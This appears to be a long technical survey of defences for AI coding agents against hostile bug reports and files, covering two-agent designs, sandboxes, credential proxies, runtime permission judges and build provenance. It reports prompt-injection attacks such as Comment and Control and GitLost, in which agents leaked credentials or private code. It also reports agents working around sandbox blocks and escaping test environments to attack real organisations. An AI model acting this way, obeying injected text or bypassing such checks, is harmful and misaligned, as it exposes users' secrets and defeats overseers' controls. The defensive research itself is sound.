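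### One agent reads and another acts

Some tasks require outside text, so an agent that never receives any can't do them. Privilege separation handles these tasks by dividing the work between two agents. The agent that reads the untrusted material can't change anything. A second agent can act, but it never reads that material directly. The security of this arrangement depends on what the two agents pass to each other.

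In one earlier design, the acting agent made a complete plan before the untrusted material was opened. In another, the reading agent could send only simple values, such as yes or no, or a choice from a list. These limits work well for predictable tasks, but a repair agent often learns what to do next only after running a test or inspecting an unexpected error.

*Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) lets an Explore Agent send a Safe Agent a short written hint at every step. The Explore Agent reads the full issue and the repository but can't run commands. The Safe Agent can run commands and edit the code but doesn't see the issue. The Explore Agent also sees what the Safe Agent has done so far, so it can limit each hint to the detail the Safe Agent lacks.

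The design has a simple mathematical description. Let T be the trusted material, U the untrusted material and Iₜ the history of the work at step t. An ordinary agent chooses its next action from all three:

Aₜ = π(T, U, Iₜ)

In Twin Agent, the Explore Agent first produces a hint, Hₜ, and the Safe Agent chooses the action using the hint in place of U:

Hₜ = πₑ(T, U, Iₜ)

Aₜ = πₛ(T, Hₜ, Iₜ), where the length of Hₜ is at most b

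The aim is to keep the Safe Agent's action close to what an ordinary agent would have done. For software repairs, the researchers set b at 100 characters because they reason that a useful hint can be short, while a successful attack on a recent model usually needs long text. A second model checks each hint for signs of an attack, and the Safe Agent's prompt describes the hints as untrusted background information.

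The researchers tested this on SWE-bench-injected, a set of 232 real bug reports to which they had added hostile instructions. Some instructions told the agent to write a secret code to a new file, and others to delete an existing file. All three designs used GPT-5.2.

| Design | Bugs fixed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary agent | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Two agents with no communication | 0% | 0% |
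| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0% |

Twin Agent's lead of three bugs is too small to show that it is better at repairs. More importantly, it stopped these attacks without an evident loss of ability. The agent in the second row, which received nothing from the bug reports, fixed none of the bugs. Twin Agent costs about twice as much to run as the ordinary agent.

An attacker who knows the design does somewhat better. The researchers used another model to write short hostile hints, then put instructions in the bug reports to make the Explore Agent copy them. The Explore Agent copied every hint, as the researchers expected. The checking model missed at least one hostile hint in 57 of the 232 tasks. In 11 tasks (4.7%), the Safe Agent eventually did what the attacker wanted.

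Hu and colleagues reran those 11 tasks five times each, and no attack succeeded. They conclude that the original failures were partly due to chance. This is only limited reassurance, because an attacker can post more than one issue. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, an attacker who made 15 attempts would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The researchers acknowledge that they offer no formal guarantee and that stronger attacks might succeed.

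The experiment did not include a disguised fix that persuaded the Safe Agent to install or download something. One hundred characters can hold a package name or a short web address, and a hint that a missing package causes the bug could look like normal advice. If the Safe Agent ran a stranger's reproducer, it would also read the program's output, which would give the attacker a second way around the 100-character limit.

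For some bugs, the Safe Agent could avoid the stranger's file. For example, the Explore Agent might report that the photograph has a width of zero, and the Safe Agent could then create its own image with the same width. This won't work when nobody knows which part of the file causes the crash.

### Reports that arrive late or never

Rules that block hostile strangers also block some helpful ones. A new user may be the first person to find a serious bug, and may have the only file that triggers it. If a rule hides the report from the agent, a maintainer has to read it, approve it and perhaps release the file. On a busy project this could take days, and some reports may never be reviewed. A maintainer can check the log of removed items to see whether the filter is too strict, but that takes time too.

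People may weaken the rule under pressure. adnanthekhan expects some developers to tire of approving Copilot's test runs and write software to approve them automatically. The same could happen with a label that lets strangers' issues reach the agent. If a maintainer labels every issue without reading it, or lets another model decide, the project again depends on a model recognizing malicious text.

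A trusted member can also bring in the harmful file by accident. If a stranger posts a link to an archive and a maintainer copies it into their own comment, the filter treats the link as approved content. GitHub Next acknowledges that its filter would also trust comments an attacker posts from a stolen maintainer account.

Trusted bots can cause a similar problem. Agentic Workflows automatically trusts Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. Dependabot's pull requests often quote release notes written by a package's developers, who may have no connection with the project.

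An agent also takes in outside code when it installs packages from public registries, and a filter for GitHub comments does not cover those packages. A project that excluded every file strangers posted in comments could still have installed one of the 57 packages that spread Miasma.

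## Running the file where it can do little harm

Containment limits what a bad file can do when it runs, on the assumption that one will get past the filters, the model and the reviewer. For example, keeping passwords off the machine prevents a password stealer from collecting any.

### The case for containment

The operating system applies a sandbox's limits to a running program however it was started, whether an attacker tricked the model, hid code in a package's installer or changed the project's test command. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks a command against its permission rules before running it, based largely on the command's text, while the sandbox restricts the process itself, even if the command does more than its name suggests.

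Containment also lets the agent use strangers' files. In the image library example, the agent can run the reporter's script, see the crash and start looking for the cause. If the script is hostile, it can reach little beyond a copy of a public project. The same limits apply to packages from public registries.

Malware that detects a sandbox and does nothing harmful there is a serious problem for Caper, which judges a program by a trial run. It is less of a problem for a maintainer who only wants the run to do no harm. But the file could still do harm if someone later runs it on an ordinary computer because nothing bad happened in the sandbox.

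However, containment can't make the agent's work trustworthy. The agent has to return something, usually a code change, and a hostile program inside the sandbox may be able to alter it.

### Types of sandbox

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to files, memory and the network. To open a file or connect to another computer, a program must make a request to the kernel, called a system call. Sandboxes either restrict these requests or put another kernel between the program and the host, which is the machine outside the sandbox.

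| Type | What separates the program from the host | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's kernel limits the files and addresses that one program and its child processes can reach | Programs started outside it keep their full access |
| Container | The program gets its own view of files, processes and the network | It shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw may let it out |
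| System-call filter | The kernel refuses certain calls or passes them to another program for a decision | It has to permit every call that ordinary tools need |
| gVisor | A substitute kernel, itself an ordinary program, handles most calls | Some software runs slowly or not at all |
| Small virtual machine | The program gets its own kernel and simulated hardware | A flaw in the virtualisation software may let it out |

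People often combine these methods. Container software usually includes a system-call filter, for example, and gVisor, an open-source project from Google, runs containers behind its substitute kernel. MicroVMs are small virtual machines that leave out most of the usual simulated hardware, so they start quickly enough for a project to use a new one for each task. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* rates a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation but also the most work to set up.

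Protection also depends on how much of the agent runs inside the sandbox. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start. Hooks and MCP helpers, which Miasma and TrustFall used, run outside it with the user's full access. To contain them, the user has to run the whole Claude Code process in a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's separate sandbox runtime, which sandboxes an entire program.

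### Keeping credentials out

An agent normally needs a key for the service that runs its model and a token for the repository. If both are on the machine where an untrusted file runs, malware in the file can steal them without breaking out of that machine.

In April 2026, security engineer Aonan Guan, working with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University, showed how easily coding agents can leak credentials. In their attack, called Comment and Control, they put instructions in pull request titles, issues and comments, and the agents revealed credentials through GitHub itself. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that the attack worked against Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot agent. The Anthropic and Google agents started automatically, while Copilot started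 only after someone assigned it the issue.

Copilot had three protections while it ran, according to Techzine: a filter that removed sensitive values from the agent's commands, a scanner that looked for secrets, and a network firewall. Guan got past all of them and exposed four credentials. The filter hid the credentials from the commands but left them elsewhere on the same machine. The firewall did not stop them from leaving because the agent sent them to GitHub, which it had to reach to do its job.

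All three companies confirmed the findings but left much of the agents' access in place. Anthropic, which rated its flaw critical, blocked one tool that the attack had used. Google added warnings to the system prompt. Guan told SecurityWeek that neither change dealt with the underlying problem, although he had not tried to fully bypass Anthropic's fix. GitHub called the weakness a known architectural limitation. Its plans for GitHub Actions, published in March, included narrower access to secrets and a firewall for outgoing connections.

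Comment and Control got the model to reveal credentials without needing a malicious file. A hostile program with the same access could have taken those credentials directly.

Keeping the credential off the machine is safer. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, a proxy outside the virtual machine holds the user's GitHub token and issues more limited credentials for use inside. On a developer's own computer, Claude Code can mask a credential so that the sandboxed command receives only a placeholder. A proxy outside the sandbox substitutes the real value when the command contacts an approved host. The user has to set up masking, which depends on an experimental feature that lets the proxy decrypt traffic.

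Malware that steals a placeholder credential can't use it elsewhere. But while the malware is running, it can still send requests through the proxy, which attaches the real credential. If that credential allows deleting a repository, the malware can delete it, so each credential should have only the permissions the task requires.

### When the agent can read too much

GitLost, Noma Security's demonstration against an Agentic Workflow, depended on the agent's wide access to the organisation's repositories. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that the workflow started when an issue was assigned.

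Noma opened an issue in a public repository and presented it as a request from a sales executive. After GitHub's automation assigned the issue, the agent copied the README files of one public and one private repository into a comment that anyone could read. GitHub had guardrails against this, but a small change in wording got around them.

An agent that answers questions may have good reasons to read widely and post comments, but having both abilities let anyone who could open an issue read private material. A sandbox around shell commands would not have prevented this, because the agent used access its owner had given it. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Noma's Sasi Levi calls the agent "a credentialed actor" with access that the attacker lacks. Noma recommends giving agents only the permissions they need and restricting what they can post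 publicly.

Reports conflict on whether the flaw has been fixed. The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reported in July that it had no code fix. *Prompt Injection Flaw Leaked Private Code via GitHub* (Cross, 2026) reported in August that GitHub had patched it, but gave no details. An owner who follows Aident's advice on limiting access doesn't have to wait for a patch.

### Cutting off the network

Malware usually needs the network to fetch more code or receive commands, and later to send out what it has found. Claude Code's sandbox limits this access by letting commands connect only through a proxy that checks each host name. With the sandbox on, the DNS lookup in 0DIN's demonstration would probably have failed, so the hidden command would not have arrived.

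File limits and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic points out that a hijacked agent with network access could send out login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox and then gain network access.

But many repairs need packages from the internet, so most products allow some connections. If anyone can publish on an approved host, an attacker can use it to bring code in or send data out. Trail of Bits fetched its script from a GitHub address on Copilot's approved list, and Anthropic warns that approving a domain as broad as github.com can let data out. Claude Code's proxy relies on the host name that the program gives and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic by default, so a hostile program may be able to reach a host that isn't on the list.

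A project can also separate the work into two stages. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the cloud version of Codex runs setup scripts with full internet access and then hands control to the agent, which has none by default. A maintainer who wants the agent to use an attachment could add it during setup, which also locks in the exact copy the agent receives. But packages run their own code during installation, so a malicious dependency can still use the internet connection in the setup stage. The project should therefore keep valuable credentials out of that stage too.

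### Deleting the machine and keeping the patch

Malware can't persist on a machine that the project deletes after each task. GitHub's hosted runners mostly work this way, but a project that supplies its own runner has to set this up itself. The task also shouldn't be able to write to a cache that a more trusted job will read, since the attacker probably reached Cline's publishing tokens through a poisoned cache.

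After a process sandbox on a laptop closes, the project folder remains, along with any changes made to it. Anthropic advises people to check the writable folders after an unattended run. On Linux, its sandbox runtime lists the sensitive settings files to protect at launch, so it does not cover those in a project that the agent downloads later. A stranger's archive could leave behind hidden Git settings that could start a program when the developer opens the folder outside the sandbox.

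It is better to take only a text patch out of the sandbox, showing the lines the agent added and removed. A patch does not include Git's local settings, so it can't carry the attack used in GitSpawn. Running Git in the suspect folder on an ordinary computer could start the attacker's program, so the maintainer should create the patch inside the sandbox or compare the changed source files with a clean copy.

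Ordinary software can then reject any compiled file in the patch and flag changes to workflows, lockfiles, test commands and tool settings for closer review. This check would have flagged the lockfile that Trail of Bits altered. The tests on the proposed change need the same isolation as the agent, because they run the new code before anyone has accepted it.

### What the main agents do by default

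The main coding agents differ considerably in how much of this they provide without any action by the user.

| Product | Default boundary | Default network access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's computer | None, because the sandbox is off | The user's own access |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Virtual machine managed by Anthropic | A list of approved hosts |
| Codex on the user's computer | Sandbox that allows writing in the project and temporary folders | Off |
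| Codex in the cloud | Separate cloud environment | Full during setup, then off |
| Copilot cloud agent | Temporary GitHub Actions environment | GitHub and a recommended list of package sources |

OpenAI applies the local Codex setting in its desktop app, command-line tool and editor extension. OpenAI's *Permissions* also describes a read-only profile and one that removes the local restrictions. Within OpenAI, Codex does not have open-ended internet access. The company's network policy, as described in *Running Codex safely*, allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. By contrast, Devin had open internet access when Rehberger tested it in 2025.

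When the sandbox is off, Claude Code's permission prompts still apply, but an approved command runs with the user's own access. The sandbox limits writing to the project, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Commands can still read almost the entire computer, including credential files. Anthropic supplies no list of credential files to block, so the user has to name them. The list of approved hosts starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks before a command contacts a new host.

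Claude Code can run commands outside the sandbox even when a user has turned it on. If the sandbox can't start, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed a setting. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude can ask to run it again outside. In the ordinary mode the user sees a prompt, unless an existing rule already permits the command. An agent may treat the block as a technical fault to work around, as Devin did with its permission error. Users can disable these retries, and an organisation can make the sandbox compulsory.

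Copilot's firewall is on by default. When it blocks a request, it adds a warning to the pull request that shows the address and the command responsible, so a maintainer can learn that a supposed image test tried to contact an unfamiliar server. GitHub notes that the firewall covers only processes the agent starts, not programs that were already running. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) explains that administrators can now control the firewall across all their repositories. Otherwise, it is configured separately for each repository.

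### How sandboxes have failed

Most known failures in coding tools involve gaps in the isolation boundary. Manifold Security found a flaw in Cursor that let commands run outside the sandbox before the user had trusted the project. IBM's researchers reached other customers' code because the machine hosting the assistant also stored that code.

A project can also weaken its own sandbox. Anthropic says a repository's settings can loosen some of Claude Code's restrictions unless the user or an administrator has locked them. Until version 2.1.285, a project could even turn the option to run blocked commands outside the sandbox back on after the user had disabled it. Access to the service that controls Docker, a widely used container system, is also dangerous because a program that can send commands to Docker can effectively control the host.

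Joos and Pradel cite reports from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 about agents that reached outside their test environments and attacked real organisations during evaluations. The incidents show that even professionals who build test environments can leave a way out. But those agents were working on security tasks, so the incidents don't show how often a password stealer in a fake bug fix would escape.

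A stronger barrier would not have stopped Comment and Control or GitLost, since neither attack had to break one. A project should therefore remove credentials and restrict the network before putting much effort into choosing between gVisor and a virtual machine. The choice matters more when the project plans to run a stranger's compiled program, which can attack the kernel directly. A disposable virtual machine with no secrets and no network access is the sensible choice for such a file.

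### Deciding during the run

A fixed sandbox applies the same limits to every task, but tasks need different access. An agent installing a tool may need to edit the user's shell startup file, while an agent correcting a README has no reason to touch it.

AgentBouncer, which Joos and Pradel presented in November 2026, makes this decision while the program runs. When a program tries to use a file, start another program or contact a server, the kernel holds the request until AgentBouncer responds. AgentBouncer first looks for an earlier decision from the same run. It then checks a fixed profile of 60 permissions for common, low-risk actions, such as reading system libraries, and any permissions it has already granted for whole folders. If none of these covers the request, a language model decides.

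The model receives the user's task, the agent's command and stated reason, and the access requested. It assesses whether the access is necessary and safe. It should refuse anything unsafe, and the less necessary a request seems, the more confident it must be that the request is safe. AgentBouncer blocks a refused request before it takes effect, and the rest of the program can usually continue.

The saved decisions and the fixed profile keep the added time and cost low. An average task without an attack involved 28,167 decisions, of which the model made only about eight. If the model had made them all, each task would have cost about $13 and taken more than 25 hours longer. With the shortcuts, AgentBouncer added 47 seconds and $0.0036. The average task time rose from 60 to 108 seconds, which is acceptable for an agent working unattended but noticeable for someone waiting at a screen.

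### The 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel started with 85 harmful goals, such as stealing data, changing system files or opening a reverse shell. They paired each goal with a real GitHub issue for the agent to repair, and tried to achieve it by four routes:

- **Prompt injection:** the task description included a harmful command, presented as a necessary setup step.
- **Malicious tool:** the agent had an extra tool that did what it advertised and also carried out the attack.
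- **Poisoned environment:** a harmful script was already on the machine, and the task description told the agent to run it.
- **Poisoned repository:** the attack started when the agent ran the tests or loaded the project's code.

Of the attacks tested, the poisoned repository most resembles a disguised fix that arrives as a pull request. The researchers ran all the attacks in isolated containers, using decoy files and their own servers. They compared AgentBouncer with an unsupervised agent and five other defences, and tested its fixed profile without the language model. The last two columns in the table come from runs without an attack.

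| Defence | What it checks | All attacks that succeeded | Poisoned repository attacks that succeeded | Harmless tool calls that failed | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 99.41% | 100% | n/a | 71.47% |
| AgentSpec | Tool calls, against fixed rules | 28.82% | 20.00% | 25.87% | 63.53% |
| LlamaGuard-Prompt | The initial prompt | 84.12% | 98.82% | n/a | 75.29% |
| LlamaGuard-Tool | Each tool call | 11.47% | 17.65% | 71.57% | 1.18% |
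| Drift | Tool calls, against a plan | 83.53% | 100% | 1.04% | 67.06% |
| AgentSentinel | System events, after they happen | 33.82% | 42.35% | 2.48% | 76.47% |
| AgentBouncer | System calls, before they happen | 10.59% | 7.06% | 0.25% | 72.94% |
| Fixed profile alone | System calls, against a list | 0% | 0% | 13.91% | 8.24% |

AgentBouncer allowed 36 of the 340 attacks, including six of the 85 from poisoned repositories. It had no clear effect on the agent's ability to repair bugs. Refusing access often did no harm because the program could work without it. For instance, many ordinary commands look up user names when they list files, and show a number instead if the lookup fails.

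### Why most of the other defences did worse

A defence that monitors only the agent's tool calls can't detect what a program does after it starts. One of the malicious tools checked whether a patch was valid and then deleted a system file, but the agent's record showed only a sensible check and the expected result. In the poisoned repositories, the record showed only a test run.

Drift writes a plan for the task and checks whether each tool call fits it. Running the tests fits almost any plan for fixing a bug, so Drift stopped none of the attacks from poisoned repositories. In the poisoned environment, it treated the harmful script as a required step because the task description included it.

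LlamaGuard-Tool stopped nearly as many attacks as AgentBouncer, but only by blocking most of what the agent tried to do. In about three quarters of its runs without an attack, the agent produced no patch. AgentSpec had a similar but smaller problem. One of its rules blocked every use of Python, which stopped many attacks but also prevented the agent from testing its work.

AgentSentinel could detect some of the programs' effects, but only after they had happened, and it then stopped the program responsible. By then, 24 attacks had done all of their damage and another 37 had done part of it. AgentSentinel also couldn't inspect the full address or the contents of a web request, so it sometimes allowed a connection to the attacker's server.

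The fixed profile stopped every attack because it blocked every action not on its list. The list did not allow writing to the project, so the agent could not save its repairs. The agent resolved only a few issues, by submitting patches without changing the project's files.

This does not show that ordinary sandboxes are impractical, because Joos and Pradel did not test a fixed profile that lets the agent write in the project folder, as Codex's default and Claude Code's sandbox both do. They accept that fixed rules may be enough for tasks with a known pattern. Routine bug repair in a disposable machine may well be such a task. Decisions made during the run are more useful on a developer's laptop, which holds personal files and is used for varied work.

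### Limits of the AgentBouncer results

No attack succeeded in 11 of the 17 categories. Most of the attacks that did succeed involved access that did not look clearly harmful, such as reading a file that might be sensitive. The successful attacks would achieve less in a sandbox with no real credentials, so AgentBouncer is best used alongside the simpler controls.

Joos and Pradel built the attack set themselves from an existing collection of risky code and tested one agent. Most results come from GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model that served as both the agent and the judge. When they used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for both roles, 7.65% of attacks succeeded and the agent resolved more issues, which suggests the method does not depend on one model.

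The attackers in the experiment did not adapt to AgentBouncer, as real ones probably would. The judge does not see the output of the agent's tools, but it reads the task description, which may be an issue written by a stranger. Attacks succeeded twice as often when the researchers put text in that description (14.12%, against 7.06% for the other two routes). A more careful attacker could write a bug report that makes the harmful access seem necessary for the fix.

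AgentBouncer also checks only what happens while the agent is working. Joos and Pradel acknowledge that it may let the agent save code that does harm later, when a CI job runs it on another machine.

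## Requiring proof of where a file came from

A sandbox limits what a program can do, but it doesn't show whether the program came from the source code its sender points to. Provenance can show this. A project that requires provenance accepts a file only if a known process built it from source code that somebody has reviewed.

### The case for checking origin

A reviewer can't read a compiled program but can read its source code. If the project can establish that a trusted builder compiled the program from that source, reviewing the source is enough.

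A stranger can give a password stealer any name and description, but would have to break into the image library's build system to get proof that the file came from there.

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework for describing how well a build resists tampering. SLSA (2026) says that provenance already protects well against impostor packages, which attackers register hoping that a project will install them by mistake. An impostor package can't show that it came from the real project's repository.

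Provenance also remains useful after a file leaves the sandbox, because a colleague who receives the program a month later can repeat the check.

All of this assumes that the reviewer would have noticed harmful source code and that nobody interfered with the build. Attackers have slipped harmful code past reviewers, and they have also tampered with builds.

### Hashes, signatures, attestations and reproducible builds

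| Check | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one from which someone calculated the hash | Who made the file, and whether the hash came from someone trustworthy |
| Signature | Someone with a particular private key signed exactly this file | Whether that person was honest, or had stolen the key |
| Build attestation | A build service recorded which source and which process produced the file | Whether an attacker interfered with the build, and whether the source is safe |
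| Reproducible build | Independent builders get the same file from the same source | Whether the source is safe |

A hash is a fixed-length value calculated from a file, usually with SHA-256, which produces 256 bits for a file of any size. Changing one byte of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The project stores the hash of the file it approved, and when a file arrives later, the software accepts it only if its hash matches the stored one.

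A signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the other. Software combines the file's hash with the private key to make the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. Keeping a private key safe for years is difficult, so Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, uses temporary ones:

1. The workflow that built the file gets a short-lived identity token from GitHub, which states which workflow is running and in which repository.
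2. The workflow creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the public key and the token to Fulcio, the part of Sigstore that issues certificates.
3. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that links the key to the workflow. It expires after about ten minutes.
4. The workflow signs, records the signature in a public log called Rekor, and discards the private key.

A build attestation is a signed statement that contains the file's hash, the version of the source and the workflow that built it. GitHub's version, artifact attestations, uses Sigstore for the signature. Once the maintainer adds a step to the build workflow, users can check a download with GitHub's command-line program by naming the repository or owner they expect it to come from.

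The expected name is essential when the file comes from a stranger, because anyone can create a repository, compile malware in it and obtain a valid attestation that correctly names the attacker's repository. SLSA therefore recommends that users require a particular builder rather than accept any valid attestation.

SLSA grades builds by level. Build Level 1 requires only that provenance exists. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent them from accessing the signing key.

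Reproducible builds take more preparation because compiled programs often contain the build time or the names of folders on the build machine, so two untampered builds of the same source can differ. Developers have to remove these differences. After that, an attacker who wants to alter the program unnoticed has to compromise every independent builder in the same way or put the harmful code in the source.

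### Correct hashes for malicious files

Suppose a stranger posts an archive as a fix for the crash in the image library and writes its SHA-256 hash underneath. The agent downloads the archive, calculates its hash and finds that it matches the posted one. The match shows that the download is complete and that nobody has replaced the archive since the stranger calculated the hash. It doesn't show that the archive is safe, because the stranger supplied both the archive and the hash, and could have done the same with a password stealer.

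The match could even do harm, because an agent may report that it verified the file, and a maintainer may take this as a sign that the file is safe. The same comparison would be useful if the hash came from a maintainer who had already examined the archive.

A lockfile can fail in the same way. When a package manager installs a package, it downloads the file from the address in the lockfile and checks that its hash matches the recorded one. In an attack like the one Trail of Bits demonstrated, the attacker's script writes the lockfile entry, so it can supply a malicious package's address along with its correct hash. The hashes then match, and every developer who installs from the lockfile receives the malicious package with no error message.

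The project can use ordinary software to reject any lockfile entry with an address outside the official registry and to compare each hash with the one the registry publishes for that version. It could also discard the agent's lockfile and generate a new one on a clean machine from the reviewed list of dependencies. Neither precaution stops a malicious package on the official registry, as in the Miasma attack.

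### A valid attestation from a compromised build

On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious but validly attested versions of TanStack, a popular family of JavaScript libraries. They released 84 versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The worm involved, Mini Shai-Hulud, spread to more than 170 packages in all, including some from the AI company Mistral.

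SLSA describes three steps:

1. The attacker opened a pull request from a fork. A workflow that measured the size of the project's code ran the proposed code with the permissions of the main repository.
2. That code put altered files in a cache of packages, which the project's release workflow later loaded. The attacker probably used a shared cache against Cline in much the same way.
3. When the release workflow ran, the altered files searched the runner's memory for the workflow's identity token. They used the token to sign the malicious packages and publish them directly to npm, without going through the workflow's own publishing step.

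Sigstore received a genuine token, so it issued a genuine certificate. The attestations named the correct repository, workflow and branch. Even a user who required the expected builder, as advised, would have accepted the packages, because that builder had produced them.

The attestation correctly recorded where the attacker made the packages. The packages did not match TanStack's reviewed source, though most people would take the attestation to mean that they did.

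Kurmi (2026), writing for the security company StepSecurity on the day of the attack, reported that the packages carried valid attestations at Build Level 3. SLSA disputes the level because npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and a Level 3 service must prevent one build from poisoning another's cache and keep signing credentials away from the build. SLSA has an interest in defending its own framework, but the distinction matters because the attack depended on both a poisoned cache and signing credentials that the build could reach.

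Kurmi called valid provenance on malicious packages extremely rare, but it may not have stayed rare. The CyberSec Guru, a small security blog, says malicious releases of another npm package, the code generator @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen, appeared later in 2026. According to the blog, the attacker again misused the project's own publishing workflow, and the releases again carried valid attestations.

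### What would have caught the TanStack packages

Level 3 isolation would have kept the altered files out of the release build, but it would not have corrected the first mistake, running a stranger's code with the repository's permissions. An attacker with that access may find other publishing credentials to steal. Projects on GitHub also currently reach Level 3 by running their builds through a shared workflow, so they still have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

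Isolation also doesn't help if the harmful code is part of the approved source. For this case, SLSA has a separate Source Track, which records how a change entered the project, including who was involved and whether the required review took place. A user can demand this evidence along with the build attestation. It shows that a review took place, but not whether the reviewer read the lockfile.

Independent rebuilders offer a different kind of protection by compiling the same source on their own machines and publishing the results. TanStack's poisoned cache would not have affected their builds, and if the build was reproducible, comparing their results with the published package would have revealed the difference.

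The attack also left a simple warning sign, since both workflow runs that published the malicious packages failed. A test step had detected a problem, but by then the attacker had already used the stolen token to publish the packages. SLSA notes that the standard tools for checking provenance don't check whether a run succeeded, and suggests an alert whenever a failed run publishes something. Because the whole attack took six minutes, such an alert would mainly have reduced how long the packages stayed available.

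### The xz backdoor

Sometimes the attacker is the person who signs the releases. XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing to it in 2021, gained the maintainer's trust over about two years, and became a co-maintainer who could publish releases. In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions with a backdoor.

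Most of the harmful code was in two binary files among the project's test data. A compression program needs damaged and unusual compressed files for testing, so two more attracted no attention. The files did nothing on their own, but the release archive also contained an altered build script that extracted the hidden code from them and inserted it into the library while the software compiled. On some Linux systems, the program that accepts remote logins loads that library, so the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on those systems.

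Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor in late March because remote logins on his test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then it had mainly reached test versions of Linux distributions.

A hash check would have passed because users received exactly the archive that Jia Tan released, and a signature check would have passed because a real maintainer had signed it. Anyone who rebuilt the software from that archive could have reproduced the backdoor too. But the altered script was not in the public Git repository, so building directly from the repository would have left the hidden code unused.

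Comparing the archive with the repository could therefore have exposed the attack. But release archives of this kind usually contain generated build files that the repository lacks, so people expected differences. Jia Tan could also have added the script to the repository, and then the only protection would have been a reviewer who understood it.

### Checking for binaries in a source tree

An insider patiently carried out the xz attack, but a stranger could try something similar by attaching a damaged photograph to a bug report. If the project keeps the photograph as a permanent test, it will have another binary file that nobody can read.

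Software can easily list the binary files in a proposed change. It should identify them by their contents, because anyone can rename a file. Compiled programs begin with recognisable sequences of bytes, and Git treats a file as binary if it finds a zero byte near the beginning. Scorecard, a free tool from the Open Source Security Foundation, lowers a project's score if the repository contains compiled programs.

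What to do with each file depends on its purpose:

- **Compiled programs and libraries:** the project can refuse these and build its own from source.
- **Archives:** the software has to unpack them in isolation and apply the same rules to everything inside.
- **Test data:** the project may need it, but can ask for a short readable script that generates the same file.
- **Very large or encoded text files:** a person should examine these, because a check for binaries will miss them, as it would have missed Miasma's main file.

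A project can also stop its build from reading its test data by compiling the software on a machine without the test folder, then adding the folder and running the tests on the finished program. With this setup, the script in xz would have had nothing to extract. Some projects generate code from their sample files and would have to reorganise first. The tests also need a sandbox, because a hostile test file can still attack the program that opens it.

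A list of binaries would have included the two xz files, along with many legitimate ones of the same type. This check works best in projects with few or no binary files, where a new one is unusual.

### Plugin4Shell: pinning a version without checking it

A hash protects a project only if software checks the file it received against that hash. In September 2026 the security company Air Security disclosed Plugin4Shell, a flaw in how four coding agents installed plugins. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, credits the discovery to Or Nevo, Dor Granat and Niv Hoffman.

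A plugin marketplace is a catalogue of extensions, each usually stored in its developer's own Git repository. The marketplace can pin a plugin to a commit, a snapshot of the project that Git identifies by a 40-character hash. Once someone has reviewed that snapshot, every user should receive the same code.

Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot requested the pinned commit from Git but did not check which commit they received. Git lets developers give a branch, a separate line of work, almost any name, including a commit's 40-character hash. If a branch's name matches a commit's hash, Git uses the branch. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore name a branch with the reviewed commit's hash, fill it with different code and make it the repository's default. The agent installed the attacker's code and reported that it had installed the pinned version.

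Gemini CLI fetched the right commit but then referred to it by the temporary name Git uses for the latest download. A branch with that name had the same effect.

The attack could also reach people who already had the plugin. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) explains that Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default. When the marketplace pinned a newer version, the agent repeated the faulty step without the user doing anything.

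An attacker still needed control of the plugin's repository. Air Security says an attacker could get it by publishing a useful plugin and turning it malicious later, or by taking over someone else's. It says its own test plugin spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was removed, and that it found 925 skills hijacked from their original maintainers.

GitHub rejects branch names that look like commit hashes, but Bitbucket and privately run Git servers allow them. GitHub cited this restriction in response to the report, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. The researchers replied that Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites. The restriction therefore protects users whose plugins are all on GitHub, but Copilot still needs its own check.

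The repair is very small. After fetching the code, the agent looks up which commit it actually has and stops if this differs from the pin. The vendors' responses varied:

| Agent | Response |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, in June |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; Air Security verified the fix on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix when Air Security published on 17 September |
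| Gemini CLI | No fix planned, because Google is retiring it |

Air Security stands to gain from the publicity because it sells a competing marketplace, which it says was not affected. However, Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) gives some independent support for Air Security's account. It checked the vendors' pages and found a public change in Codex that verifies the commit of a downloaded plugin. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 don't mention the flaw, so users who rely on them to decide when to update would have had no reason to hurry.

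Google advises Gemini CLI users to move to Antigravity, which has no plugin pinning of this kind. Users who move avoid the flaw but go without the assurance that a working pin would give.

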